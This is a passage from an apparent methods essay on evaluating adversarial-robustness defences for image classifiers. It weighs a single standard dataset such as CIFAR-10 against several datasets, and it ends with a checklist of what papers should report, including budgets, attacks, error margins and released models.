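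Even on the same dataset, a higher score may not come from a better method. Pan and Yao point out that the top leaderboard entries also differ in network, training schedule and synthetic data. Their benchmark trains more than twenty methods on the same networks with the same settings and no extra images. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) followed that protocol, reused the published baselines and reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, against 50.10% for an earlier fast method, NuAT. The gain is larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which is about 0.2 points for both methods. It could still be due to the particular test images used, unless the two methods' results differ on fewer than about 3% of them.

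Wu, Liu and colleagues give the strongest evidence that one dataset may be enough. The 6,466 network designs they tested ranked similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet pictures shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. They suggest searching for robust designs on a small dataset and using them on larger ones. This would save a lot of computing, since their three datasets took about 107,000 GPU hours. But the designs range from very poor to good, which makes the rankings agree more than they would for designs of similar quality. All three datasets also consist of tiny photographs of everyday things.

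A second dataset can widen the gap between methods that score close together on the first. In Pan and Yao's results, a method called GAT trails the best one by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 4.8 on CIFAR-100. A method's settings may also need to change between datasets. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its method collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 at one setting, and recommends a larger value there. The method that reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 also needed new settings for CIFAR-100, with one parameter cut from 4.0 to 1.25. Someone who tried these methods only on CIFAR-10 would not learn that they need retuning, which takes extra training runs.

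Which consideration wins depends on the claim:

- For a small gain over existing defences, the standard dataset wins, along with a shared protocol. On a new dataset the tester would have to retrain every rival, and readers would have to trust that the tester had trained them well.
- For a claim that a method works in general, variety wins. The same goes for a new type of network, or for settings that someone tuned on CIFAR-10.
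- For a single narrow application, one dataset can be enough, as the review of tabular studies also concludes for cases such as fraud detection. It should come from that application, whether or not anyone else uses it.

Most papers that propose a defence make the first claim in their tables and the second in their abstracts, so they need both kinds of evidence.

### What a paper should report about its dataset

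- The reason for choosing the dataset, and any others that the team considered or tried and dropped.
- The version and split, the image size at which the attack acts, and every group of images left out, with scores before and after leaving them out.
- All training data, including synthetic images, and every setting that changed between datasets.
- The norm and the budget, with robust accuracy at several budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.
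- Clean accuracy, next to that of an undefended model with the same network. Bunzel argues for making this standard.
- The score of a constant answer, and the pilot scores if the dataset is new to robustness testing.
- The attacks and their settings, including at least one attack designed for the defence in question.
- The number of test images and training runs, the margin of error, and a file with the result for each image.
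- How well people recognized the attacked images, how many people took part and what they knew beforehand.
- The code and the trained model. Carlini and colleagues ask for the very model that produced the published scores, since a retrained copy may behave differently.
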